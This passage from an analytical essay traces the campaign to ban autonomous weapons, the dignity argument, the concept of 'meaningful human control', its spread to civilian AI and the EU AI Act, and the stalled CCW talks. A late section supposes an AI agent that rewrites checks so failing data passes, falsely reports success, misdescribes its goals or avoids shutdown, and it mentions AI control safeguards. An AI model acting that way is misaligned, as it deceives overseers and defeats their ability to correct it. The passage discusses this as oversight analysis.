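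The focus on civilians nevertheless lasted. ICRAC's Berlin statement mentioned the danger to civilians in its first sentence in 2010, and the campaign was still warning of "tragic mistakes" on its website in 2019. The focus lasted because most of the member organisations worked to protect civilians, and because the diplomats in Geneva were there to discuss the laws of war. The campaigners also believed that killer robots would endanger civilians, and they were right given the technology of the time.

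### No victims, no typical wound and no particular weapon

The table sets autonomous weapons, as they stood around 2020, beside two weapons that governments had already agreed to ban.

| | Antipersonnel mines | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims campaigners could show | Many, with hospital records and photographs | Hardly any | None |
| Typical injury | Lost limbs | Permanent blindness | None of its own |
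| What a ban has to cover | A device that people can recognise | Lasers designed to blind | A function that armies can add to many weapons |
| Existing rule to build on | Distinction | No unnecessary suffering | Distinction, while machines remain bad at it |
| Military value | Limited, according to studies the campaigners used | Small for lasers built only to blind | Potentially large |

The case of blinding lasers suggests that a campaign can do without victims. Their absence is the difference people notice most between the campaigns against killer robots and landmines, but the ICRC also had few casualties to point to when it opposed blinding lasers. It brought in doctors and psychologists to explain what sudden, incurable blindness does to a person, and most people could imagine being blind by closing their eyes.

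Autonomous weapons cause no typical injury that people can picture. Someone killed by an autonomous gun has the same wounds as someone killed by a soldier with a rifle. A photograph of the body could not show what was wrong with the weapon, because the objection is to how the weapon chose its target.

A photograph of the weapon wouldn't help much either, because a weapon may act autonomously only some of the time. Suppose a drone finds a vehicle by itself, then waits for an operator to approve the attack. After a change of settings, the same drone attacks without waiting. An inspector could not tell by looking at the drone which setting was on, and a treaty that banned the drone would also ban its acceptable use with an operator's approval.

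Diplomats spent a long time defining autonomy in weapons. Some early discussions considered whether machines could have free will. Most participants eventually settled on a narrower definition, selecting and attacking targets without human intervention. This definition first appeared in the US Defense Department's 2012 policy, and the ICRC and the campaign also use it.

This made the talks more practical, but it also meant that some of the weapons in question already existed. For decades, missile defences had been shooting at incoming missiles without waiting for a person. Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives at it, was another example. Few people want to get rid of ship defences, so campaigners had to explain why one kind of autonomous weapon was an outrage and another was acceptable. The lack of an obvious line between the two made it harder to stigmatise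 autonomous weapons.

The name "killer robots" was meant to make up for some of this. It was short and alarming, and reporters liked it. *Ban 'killer robots,' rights group urges* (Smith, 2012), published the day the report was released, opened with "Hollywood-style robots" that could shoot people without permission from their human handlers. But such robots do not exist yet, so governments that opposed a treaty could dismiss the talks as premature speculation, much as most governments had once dismissed the proposal on blinding lasers.

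The military value of autonomous weapons may be a bigger obstacle than any of this, because better framing can make a weapon look worse but can't do much about how useful it is. Landmine campaigners could cite studies which found that mines had little effect on the outcome of wars. Advocates of autonomous weapons, however, expect them to need fewer personnel, to keep working when an enemy jams the radio link, and to react faster than any human operator. Some of these hopes may be exaggerated, but campaigners can hardly tell military leaders that they don't matter.

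### What happens when the sensors improve

Rosert and Sauer want a ban and agree that "civilian" is too vague and too dependent on context to translate into software, whether engineers write the rules by hand or train the system on examples. But they worry about relying on this argument, because if the objection to autonomous weapons is that they cannot tell civilians from combatants, it no longer applies to a weapon that can. Opponents of a treaty had already noticed this and kept drawing campaigners into debates about hypothetical technology, which Rosert and Sauer consider rather pointless.

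In 2019 they thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that machines would acquire something like a commander's common sense. It looks much less unlikely now that AI models can watch a video of a street and explain, often correctly, what the people in it are doing. A cheap drone in the smoke, with an enemy trying to fool it, faces a much harder problem. But a pre-emptive ban is supposed to last for decades, and a forecast about what software will never be able to do is a weak basis for one.

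The focus on civilians also leaves room for a compromise that campaigners don't want. If the problem is harm to civilians, governments could restrict autonomous weapons to places with hardly any civilians, such as the high seas or a marked zone of a battlefield, instead of banning them. That might be a good outcome for anyone who cares only about civilian casualties, but Rosert and Sauer think letting a machine kill soldiers would also be wrong, even if it never harmed a civilian.

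### The argument from dignity

Dignity, in this debate, means that every person has a worth that others must respect, so nobody may treat a person as a mere object. Germany's constitution opens with the idea, and the preamble to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights refers to it. Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, brought it into the UN debate on autonomous weapons. In May 2013, a month after the campaign's launch, he submitted a report to the UN Human Rights Council and called on governments to adopt national moratoria, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. Heyns also raised the risk to civilians, but he held that a machine that kills people violates their dignity however accurately it chooses them.

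The argument is roughly that whoever kills someone should at least understand that the target is a human being, because killing is so serious. A machine does not understand what it means to take a life. It only compares sensor readings with a target description, and so treats the person as data. This applies to soldiers as much as to children, and better sensors would not change it.

Rosert and Sauer credit Heyns, several philosophers, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch with making this argument before them. They proposed putting it ahead of other arguments. When government experts in Geneva drew up ten possible guiding principles in August 2018, five were about law and none mentioned dignity.

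An obvious objection to the dignity argument is that the victims die whether a person or a machine kills them. Rosert and Sauer give two answers. First, they borrow the philosopher Peter Asaro's argument that a death without an intentional human decision behind it is "meaningless and arbitrary". Second, they point to the effect on the society that does the killing. Democracies already fight many of their wars with little burden on their own citizens, and if no soldier even has to live with having pulled the trigger, a country may stop thinking about whom it kills.

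The answer about arbitrary deaths seems weak. A gunner who shells a map reference ten miles away does not see the people there or recognise them as individuals. If their deaths violate dignity, so does much of ordinary warfare. Otherwise, it must be enough that a person decided to fire, and a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has also made a decision. Dignity alone does not explain how close the decision has to be to the death. The answer about society is more persuasive, partly because it does not depend on what the victim experiences. But it is a prediction about how people will behave, so evidence could prove it wrong.

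Critics also object that dignity is too vague. Rosert and Sauer reply that the laws of war contain many vague ideas, such as proportionality and unnecessary suffering, that are still usable. This is fair, although armies and courts have had a long time to work out what those ideas mean in practice. Another objection is that the Geneva forum deals with the laws of war, where dignity is not a central concept. Rosert and Sauer answer that the debate does not have to stay there and that the idea is more familiar in the UN General Assembly.

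Rosert and Sauer also deny that they are making people choose between law and morality. Campaigners often connect the two through the Martens Clause, an old provision in the laws of war under which "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people in cases that treaties don't cover. Rosert and Sauer don't object to this, but they think the moral point is strong enough on its own and that invoking the clause starts another legal dispute, since lawyers disagree about what it does.

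The dignity argument is hardest to defend when autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. Suppose an army must clear a town of fighters, and experience shows that its autonomous weapons kill half as many residents by mistake as its soldiers do. Someone who objects to the weapons because of civilian harm should now want the army to use them, while someone who objects on grounds of dignity should still say no and accept that more residents will die. Rosert and Sauer consider it a strength of their argument that such results cannot defeat it, though the residents might disagree. Anyone choosing which argument to put first needs a response to this case, and reasonable people disagree about what it should be.

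### A duty of human control

If the weapon is hard to define, a treaty could instead define what people must do. Rosert and Sauer want "meaningful human control" at the core of the campaign's message, and a treaty could make this a positive duty by requiring that a person keep control over the decision to attack, whatever weapon an army uses. Nobody would then need to settle which machines count as killer robots. The same drone would comply in the morning, when it waited for approval, but not in the afternoon, when it attacked without it.

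A duty is harder to campaign for than a ban. "Ban landmines" is easy to understand, but "maintain an adequate degree of human control" leaves open what is adequate, and almost any government will say it already complies. There is also a risk that someone with two seconds to approve each target will count as being in control.

The campaign adopted much of this but kept its demand for a ban. In 2019 it published a paper on the elements of a future treaty that included a positive obligation to keep human control. The coalition is now called Stop Killer Robots, and the mission statement in its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) calls for a treaty "to prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons. When governments met in Geneva in March 2025, the campaign asked them to prohibit systems that target people, and complained that the draft under discussion omitted this prohibition.

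That demand fits the dignity argument but not the earlier one about civilian harm. Nobody's dignity is at stake when a ship's defences shoot down a missile, so campaigners who make the dignity argument have a reason to leave such systems alone and concentrate on machines that target people. Whether a weapon targets people is a much clearer test than whether it is autonomous, though an imperfect one, because a drone that attacks tanks will also kill their crews.

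Dignity had been part of the campaign's case since 2013, and the coalition had been talking about human control for years, so Rosert and Sauer can't simply be credited with changing its position. Sauer also belongs to ICRAC, one of the campaign's founding members. Campaigners changed which argument they put first, but they remained concerned about civilians. Nicole van Rooijen, who became executive director in January 2025, writes in the annual report that military use of AI is already contributing to significant harm to civilians.

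### What the public thinks

Polls matter more in this debate than in most, because campaigners cite them as evidence of the "public conscience" in the Martens Clause. Rosert and Sauer also rely on them, citing a 2013 survey by Charli Carpenter in which 55 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons, and a 2018 YouGov poll in which 71 per cent of Germans were against handing control of weapons in war to AI. International online polls, some published by the campaign itself, had similar results and suggested that opposition was growing. In November 2019 the campaign announced that 73 per cent of people in a European poll favoured a ban.

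The figures are not directly comparable, since opposing a weapon, refusing to give AI control of weapons and supporting a treaty are different positions. The American result is also weaker than it sounds, because 45 per cent either supported the weapons or took no side. Still, it is hard to read these polls as evidence that the public is keen on them.

People's reasons for opposing killer robots help the dignity argument more than the number of people opposed. In the campaign's international polling, opponents mainly said that these weapons would cross a moral line. Rosert and Sauer describe the public's reaction as mostly visceral rather than legal, and expect an appeal to dignity to match it. They quote a sceptic, the Sheffield researcher Amanda Sharkey, who grants that calling something against human dignity "evokes a strong visceral response".

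However, people who react strongly at first may answer differently if the question changes. A poll that asks about autonomous weapons in general cannot show what the same people would say if a hostile country already had them, or if using them would keep their own soldiers alive. Those are the circumstances in which a government would decide. The wording could also matter, since someone who says no to "killer robots" may be thinking of a film and might feel differently about an automatic gun that guards a base. The polls are decent evidence that people dislike the idea, but weaker evidence of the settled public conscience that the legal argument needs.

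### Digital dehumanisation

If the wrong lies in a machine treating a person as data, it is not obviously limited to war. Police forces use software to recognise faces, and border agencies use it to decide whom to stop. The campaign calls what these uses share with killer robots "digital dehumanisation". In this framing, autonomous weapons are the most extreme example of a problem that also exists outside war.

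Stop Killer Robots describes the connection as a "pipeline of harm". It begins when somebody collects people's personal data without their informed consent. An institution then uses the data to control people and feeds it into algorithms that can eventually pick out individuals as targets. Van Rooijen calls autonomous weapons "merely the endpoint" of this process. The campaign now says it wants to build norms against killing by machine in policing and border control as well as in warfare.

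It has also widened its mandate to cover AI systems that help people choose targets but don't attack on their own. Late in 2025 it published an interview about two such systems, Lavender and Habsora, which Israel's armed forces reportedly used in Gaza to list people and buildings to attack. These systems fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon because a person approves each strike. But that approval may do little to address the objection that software turns people into entries on a list.

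The wider description also gave the campaign the victims' perspectives that Boillot had missed in 2013, including those of people in war zones and people who have got into trouble because of a faulty face-recognition match. These people are not victims of killer robots in the original sense, which may be why the campaign needed the wider description to talk about them.

Bias is a large part of the new case. Stop Killer Robots says on its website that it seeks to challenge inequalities and oppressions that technology reproduces or makes worse. In *Spread the word*, its appeal to supporters, the campaign invites people working against "creeping automation in society" to share their stories. In Paraguay, the member organisation TEDIC turned its office into an exhibition on AI and automated violence, which more than 200 people attended. A government with no prospect of building an autonomous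 weapon might find a discussion of surveillance more relevant to its own citizens than one about robot tanks.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic had started with the laws of war, but they moved in the same direction. In May 2025, during UN consultations in New York, they presented a new report at an event called "A hazard to human rights: autonomous weapons systems and digital decision-making". Speakers from Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the ICRC discussed technologies that could become parts of autonomous weapons, including predictive tools and remote biometric surveillance, which identifies people at a distance by features such as their faces.

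Some of the new arguments have the same weakness as the old one, because better technology could answer them. If the complaint about face recognition is that it makes more mistakes with darker skin, a company can answer it by training the system on more varied faces, just as better sensors would answer the complaint about indiscriminate weapons. A more accurate system might even be worse for the people it tracks. Better technology would not answer the claim that sorting people by data is degrading, but that claim is much more sweeping, since hospitals and tax offices sort people by data mostly without degrading anyone. Campaigners would need to say when sorting becomes dehumanising. The likely answer is that it depends on what the institution does to people and whether they can object, which moves attention from the machine to the institution.

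Breadth also has a practical drawback. The campaign says its main aim is still a treaty on autonomous weapons, and that it does not seek to be the expert at every stage of the pipeline. That seems wise for an organisation with 301 member groups but only about 1.2 million Swiss francs in donations and grants in the part of 2025 when it operated independently. A treaty on weapons would do little about a police database, and it is unclear whether talking about the database makes governments more willing to sign the treaty. Talking about it has helped the campaign find allies, though. Privacy International, which works on surveillance, joined the campaign for an event at the UN that October.

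The wider frame covers far more of AI than *Losing Humanity* did, but it is still about what people and institutions do with the technology. At each stage of the pipeline, someone decides to collect the data, buy the software or approve the strike, and the remedy is to forbid that decision or hold someone accountable for it. Alignment is only a marginal part of this frame. If designers meant a recognition system to be accurate for everyone and it fails for some groups, that is arguably a small alignment failure, because the system does not do what they intended.

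The campaign's vision also includes "the principle of human control over emerging technologies". In the campaign's documents, this principle is about keeping people responsible for the force they use, though it sounds similar to what people who fear a loss of control are asking for. A police system that misled its officers about what it was doing would need a different remedy, because the officers could follow every rule about human control and still not know they had lost it.

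## "Meaningful human control" and its spread from weapons to AI in general

On 26 March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". This was the kind of promise campaigners wanted, but a Ministry of Defence doctrine note from 2011 had allowed for less human control. It described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. According to the note, letting the drone fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be "entirely legal" if the system had assessed the target properly under the laws of war.

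Article 36, the small organisation that Moyes and Nash had set up in 2011, replied in April with a paper on British policy. It pointed out that somebody always sets the parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon. A government could therefore keep Lord Astor's promise while a machine chose whom to kill. Article 36 asked Britain to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", which required at least three things. The operator and planners must have enough information about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular target, and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

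Article 36 accepted that some weapons, such as the missile defences on ships, already fired without waiting for a person. The argument for their legality was that the operator understood what would set off the sensor and controlled where and for how long it was switched on. Article 36 complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how tight those limits had to be.

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits Article 36 with coining the phrase "meaningful human control" and cites the April 2013 paper. The general idea is older. ICRAC's Berlin statement warned in 2010 of losing human control of weapons, and the US Defense Department referred to human control in its 2012 policy. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) says that meaningful human control has no single originator, which is fair for the general idea.

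### Why "attacks", and why "meaningful"

Moyes explained the wording in a background paper he wrote for Article 36 in April 2016, when diplomats met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. The laws of war require "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to check that the target is military, choose a suitable weapon, and call off the attack if circumstances change. Moyes took this to mean that humans must make a judgement about each attack. On his reading, if a machine goes from one attack to the next on its own, nobody is doing what the law requires. Unlike the argument about civilian casualties, this one did not depend on how accurate the machine was.

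A single attack can include several shots at several targets, and Moyes worried that autonomous weapons would stretch the meaning of "attack". If a commander sent out a swarm to destroy every tank in a province over the next week, and this counted as one attack, a single legal judgement at the start would cover all of it. An operation that looked lawful as a whole could then contain many unlawful strikes. The word "individual" was meant to prevent this, but neither Moyes nor the law sets a limit on how large an attack can be. He thought a commander could reasonably attack a group of fighting vehicles in a limited area that she knew about. The wider the area, the less she would know about what was around the vehicles, and at some point her judgement would be worth very little.

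Moyes based the word "meaningful" on two premises he expected most people to share. The first was that it is unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control. The second was that a person who presses a button because a computer suggests it, without understanding why, is not really in control. Human control was therefore necessary and had to be substantial, but he deliberately left open how much was required because he wanted governments to negotiate it. He wrote that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would have raised the same question, though he preferred "meaningful" partly because it sounded less bureaucratic. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* (2024), Heather Roff, an academic who worked with him on the idea, recalled that Moyes privately called it a "political concept", meant to get states to negotiate a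 ban.

### An AI safety grant for a disarmament idea

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit whose founders, including Jaan Tallinn of Skype, were worried about where advanced AI was heading. In January 2015 it published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI robust and beneficial. Article 36's *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control* reports that the accompanying research priorities already included meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. Elon Musk gave $10 million for the research the letter called for. According to its *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015), the institute chose 37 AI safety teams to share about $7 million, some of it from the Open Philanthropy Project.

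GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* lists the 37 projects, which included one on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values and Roff's on keeping AI-driven weapons under meaningful human control. Roff received $136,918, about 2 per cent of the total. The Future of Life Institute's grant record, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, says that governments and organisations had adopted the phrase but left its content open, and that Article 36 would take the results to diplomats. Kumar's (2016) profile for the institute, *AI Researcher Heather Roff*, put the project under the heading "AI Safety Research".

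People worried about advanced AI paid to develop a concept that a disarmament group had invented, and this link between the two fields is unusually well documented. Roff and Moyes had begun working together in 2014, before the funding, but Roff says the money paid for meetings of experts and for the first dataset on automation in weapons systems.

The main result was a briefing paper for the same Geneva meeting. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, named four elements of human control, which also appear in Moyes's own paper:

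- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context
- timely human action, and a potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

Roff and Moyes presented these as principles for controlling technology in general and only then applied them to weapons, which made the list easy to reuse. Some of the details are stricter than the headings suggest. A transparent system, for instance, is one that an operator can question about its goals, subgoals and reasoning. "Timely" is looser, since it could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and where events move too fast for people, Roff and Moyes allowed another system to intervene instead.

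Roff and Moyes also argued that control has to exist before, during and after an attack. Beforehand, engineers and buyers should design for it, and armies should train for it. They pointed to the biologists who paused research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s as evidence that scientists can restrain themselves, but doubted that weapons designers would do so unless outsiders expected it of them. During the fighting, a commander close to the action has to judge each attack, and a general's approval of the whole campaign is not enough. Afterwards, somebody has to be answerable for what happened.

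The last layer depends on treating weapons as tools. Under existing law, commanders are responsible for failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates only if they had effective control over those subordinates. A commander could deny having such control over an autonomous weapon if it counted as a kind of subordinate, but if it is a tool, she is responsible for using it. Roff had suggested elsewhere that advanced weapons might soon resemble the marine mammals that navies train to find mines, whose handlers can be at fault for training them badly. A trained dolphin isn't quite a tool, however, because it can learn something other than what its handler meant to teach.

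### Governments adopt the phrase and argue about it

The phrase spread quickly, and many states welcomed it at the Geneva talks in May 2014. But UNIDIR noticed that people were already dropping "over individual attacks", so one speaker might mean control over the weapon and another control over each attack. In a memo to diplomats, Human Rights Watch (2016) added the phrase to its definition of killer robots, calling them weapons that select and attack targets "without meaningful human control". The ICRC spoke of human control over "critical functions" such as selecting and attacking targets. By 2021 it also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people (*Meaningful human command*, 2023).

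The United States preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), American officials thought "control" was misleading because it suggests a tool that needs constant human input. *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, attributes this preference to US fears that weapons it already had would come under scrutiny and that human checks would slow it down against China.

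*Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept* (Kakko, 2022) reports that Israel spoke of "appropriate human involvement" and Britain of "meaningful human involvement", while Russia said that the phrase "meaningful human control" merely politicised the discussion. In 2018 the chair of the talks put the competing terms in a table, with four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns on either side of the word "human", from which delegates could have made 192 different phrases.

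Roff argued in December 2016 that the American wording and Article 36's meant much the same thing, since both assume that the law binds people, not weapons. She was probably right about the law, but the wording still mattered politically, because the United States used its version to argue that no single level of human judgement suits every situation and that computers might perform some functions better.

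### Vague, easy to fake and perhaps too permissive

Critics have complained from the start that "meaningful human control" is vague. Moyes replied that this missed the point, since any adjective is vague until governments agree on what it requires. UNIDIR added that the laws of war contain other undefined terms, and Rosert and Sauer later made a similar point about dignity. These answers were good early on but are less convincing after a decade of talks, and in 2024 Roff herself wrote that she had not seen much clarity result.

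There has been some progress. Masoud Zamani, in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), reviews the kinds of control that states listed for a 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General. People should be able to limit a weapon's targets, area and duration, change its objectives, and switch it off. They should also be able to use their judgement to the extent that the laws of war require, which leads back to the question of what those laws require. Zamani also points out that the list ignores differences between weapons. Some munitions, for example, can't be recalled once activated. He thinks the phrase works better as a guide for designing and reviewing weapons than as a rule for the battlefield. An official could use the list to ask sensible questions about a new weapon, but it gives no standard for rejecting one.

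Another worry is that a person will approve whatever the machine suggests. Kakko imagines someone in a box with a screen and two buttons, yes and no. With no reason to doubt the system, the person will keep pressing yes, because people tend to trust machines, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Kakko's examples of mistakes in existing systems include a 1988 case in which an American warship with an automated air defence system shot down an Iranian airliner that had been misidentified as a fighter.

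Moyes's premise about button-pressing rules out this kind of control, and the 2016 elements include accurate information and timely judgement. But they don't specify how many seconds an operator needs, or how an outsider could tell whether she had thought about the strike. An army could produce training certificates and a signed approval for every strike and still be running Kakko's box.

The phrase may also make autonomous weapons more acceptable. If a ban covers only weapons without meaningful human control, it presumably allows the others. Kakko thinks the concept "might even enable" their use and counts this in its favour. Roff describes an aircraft that flies to an area, assesses the threats, picks a missile, fires it and flies home, and says this could be completely permissible. She also warns against preferring an unguided mortar to a more accurate system just because a human fires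 it.

Article 36 accepted that some autonomous weapons would remain legal. Moyes proposed defining the prohibited ones as those that operate without the necessary human control, so the approach depended on drawing a line between acceptable and unacceptable autonomy. Critics who mainly want a responsible person behind every attack can accept this, but those who think it degrading for a machine to select people as targets need a separate rule, such as the one the ICRC wants, because the machine still selects people even when the commander is well informed.

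### From weapons to driverless cars

Much of the phrase's spread beyond weapons began with two philosophers at Delft University of Technology. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) noted that policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. They took one from the literature on free will, which asks when people control their actions well enough to be responsible for them. One answer is that a person's way of deciding must respond to reasons and be their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors while a neighbour lies injured in the street fails the first condition, because they may see good reason to help but still not act on it.

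Applied to machines, this gives two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts, and to still do so if those reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate it with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. The software was very accurate, but most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, and it was tracking the snow instead of the animals. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

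The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system both to understand what it can do and to realise that others may hold them responsible for it. If the programmers know the weapon's limits but think that responsibility lies with the commander, and the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody satisfies the condition.

This account differs considerably from Article 36's. It does not require a person to approve each attack shortly before it happens, and the reasons a system tracks may be those of its designers or of legislators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the odd consequence that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, because it is doing what she wants. They regard control as necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

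Without the reference to attacks, the concept could apply to almost anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied it to driverless cars and suggested that a car that cannot handle cyclists safely might still be under meaningful human control if planners gave it a separate lane. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied the tracking condition to cars that switch between human and automatic driving, such as Teslas with Autopilot. *Meaningful human control* (2021) proposed four properties that developers could build into AI systems in general. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), Veluwenkamp described the phrase as an invention of the weapons debate that people now used in many other contexts. This counts as documented borrowing because these writers took over the phrase and most of them name the weapons debate as its source.

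### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also seems to borrow the idea of meaningful human control. Its *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. According to the European Commission's summary, overseers must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, two competent people must verify critical decisions, with some exceptions for police and border control. Roff and Moyes's elements would fit quite easily among these requirements. The duties apply from December 2027 for some high-risk systems and from August 2028 for others.

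However, the evidence for a connection is thin. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace the human oversight requirement through the European Commission's 2018 AI strategy, its expert group's 2019 guidelines and a 2020 White Paper, all of which were about civilian technology. They also connect the expert group's thinking to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions.

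Even the word "meaningful" has a source in European law. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the GDPR already requires a "meaningful" level of human involvement. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the expert group as wanting AI to leave "meaningful opportunity for human choice". European law had restricted purely automated decisions since a 1995 directive, long before the campaign group Article 36 existed.

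Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, give some support to the other view. They write that lawyers had long debated human oversight of autonomous weapons before the EU extended the discussion to civilian AI, and they mention a 2021 European Parliament report that demanded meaningful control over AI-enabled weapons. People in EU politics therefore knew the phrase, and it quite possibly had some influence on the Act. But data protection law is enough to explain Article 14, and anyone trying to keep people in charge of a machine would probably ask for information, time and a way to switch it off.

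### A loitering munition and an AI agent

The four elements work well for a simple weapon. Suppose a commander wants to use a loitering munition, a circling drone like the Harpy, to destroy an air defence battery in an empty valley. She confines the munition to a square three kilometres on each side and to 20 minutes, after which it disarms itself. Tests have shown which radar signals set it off, so the technology is fairly predictable. Recent surveillance has found no other radar in the square, so she has accurate information. She decides to launch while that information is fresh, and if something goes wrong, investigators will start with her decision. She may not be able to call the munition back, but the time limit partly substitutes for a recall. Most people who accept the concept would probably say she has meaningful control, although nobody is watching when the munition picks its target.

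If the commander instead set the same munition to search a square 30 kilometres on each side for nine hours, it would cover 100 times the area for 27 times as long. She could no longer foresee what it would hit, because an airport's radar might come on long after her surveillance was out of date. Moyes argued that in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer time always mean less control.

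A company might give a general-purpose AI agent three days to move its customer records to a new system and make sure they pass a set of checks. A manager starts the agent, knows what she wants and will take the blame if it goes badly. She can limit which computers it may use, stop it from spending money and set a deadline. So far, the elements of meaningful human control over weapons also apply here.

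It is less clear what corresponds to an individual attack. The agent may take thousands of steps, most of them trivial and a few irreversible, such as deleting the old database. If the manager has to approve every step, she will soon be sitting in Kakko's box. If she approves only the whole task, she is like the commander who gave one order for a week of tank-hunting. She could sensibly ask the agent to stop before any irreversible step, but then she depends on it to recognise those steps and tell her.

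The more serious problem is that the agent could give the manager false information about its own work. If some of the records fail the checks, the agent could repair them or report the failure, but it could also rewrite the checks so that everything passes and then tell her that the job is done. She would have accurate information about what she wanted but not about what had happened. The commander's surveillance may be wrong too, but it does not come from the munition, whereas the manager's false information would come from the system she was supposed to control.

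Asking the agent about its goals, as Roff and Moyes recommend, may not help, because its answer may not describe what caused its actions. The manager could still shut it down, but only if she had noticed something wrong and the agent had not found a way to avoid being shut down.

Roff and Moyes came close to this problem. They wrote that if a user's goal changes, "human control would require that the system be aligned with that new goal", and that transparent functions should give assurance that it is. This is a reasonable specification for a weapon that seeks radars. Alignment researchers would agree with the requirement, but they have not solved the problem of how to meet it. Developers train an AI model by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and a model can behave well in training for reasons that lead it to behave badly later, just as the wolf software would have mislabelled a husky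 in the snow.

The tracking condition is a good description of what alignment researchers want, since it covers how a system would act if circumstances were different. It also requires the system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons, but it doesn't specify how to build or check such a system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven knew some of the alignment literature. They cite a 2006 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about alignment, for another case of software that learned the wrong thing, a story about tanks and cloudy skies.

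Replacing "control" with "command" does not help either. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes this change because control conflicts with autonomy and officers already delegate to subordinates who have some freedom of action. Command arguably better describes how people use AI agents, but it relies on alignment even more than control does, since delegation works only if the subordinate is trying to do roughly what the commander intended.

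The limits on area and time, the least philosophical part of the concept, transfer best to AI agents. Restricting an agent's access, budget and running time reduces the harm it can do even if its goals are wrong. Some AI safety researchers work on such safeguards under the name "AI control", on the working assumption that the model may be acting against its users. The safeguards therefore have to withstand a model's attempts to get around them. The commander doesn't face this problem with a munition, which may stray outside its set area because of a fault but won't try to escape.

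## The attempt to repeat the landmine treaty, 2014 to 2026

The diplomats arguing over "meaningful human control" met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a forum that campaigners had already abandoned twice. In November 2013, seven months after the campaign's launch, the CCW's member states agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and a new campaign could hardly refuse that offer. The CCW had also produced the ban on blinding lasers.

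In the earlier campaigns, however, the talks started in the CCW but finished outside it. Canada invited willing governments to Ottawa as soon as the 1996 review conference had failed to ban landmines. In November 2006, another review conference refused to open negotiations on cluster munitions, and Norway started its own process three months later. Each effort began after a single failed conference and produced a treaty text within a year and a half. On autonomous weapons, governments have failed to agree to negotiate a treaty at two review conferences, in 2021 and 2026, and the talks are still in the CCW in Geneva.

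### From informal talks to the failure of 2021

The first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons lasted four days in May 2014. Diplomats listened to engineers, lawyers and philosophers, but had no authority to decide anything. They held two more informal meetings, in April 2015 and April 2016. That December a review conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which despite its name consists largely of diplomats and is open to every member state. The group was supposed to start in August 2017, but some governments had not paid their dues to the convention, so it first met in November.

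The group could make recommendations only by consensus. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that it negotiate a binding treaty, but several military powers, including the United States and Russia, refused. The following year the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which had no legal force. One, which no government had disputed, was that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. Another was that people remain responsible for decisions to use them.

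Because of the pandemic, the group met for only one week in 2020, partly online. It met three times in 2021 but could not agree on what to recommend to that December's review conference. Many governments wanted the conference to grant a mandate to negotiate. The United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead, Russia saw no need for new law, and the conference agreed only to ten more days of talks in 2022. The first session opened in March, shortly after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia objected to the agenda, and delegates had to meet informally.

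### The argument for leaving the CCW

In November 2022 Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic published *An Agenda for Action*, which concluded that the CCW would not produce a treaty and that governments should negotiate one elsewhere. The report drew on the treaties against landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and described two ways of negotiating outside the CCW.

One option was an independent process like those that Canada and Norway had led. In such a process, a government invites whoever is willing, and the participants set their own rules and deadline. They can also deny a vote to states that oppose a treaty. Before the final negotiations on both landmines and cluster munitions, governments had to endorse a declaration supporting the goal to participate fully, and the rest could only observe.

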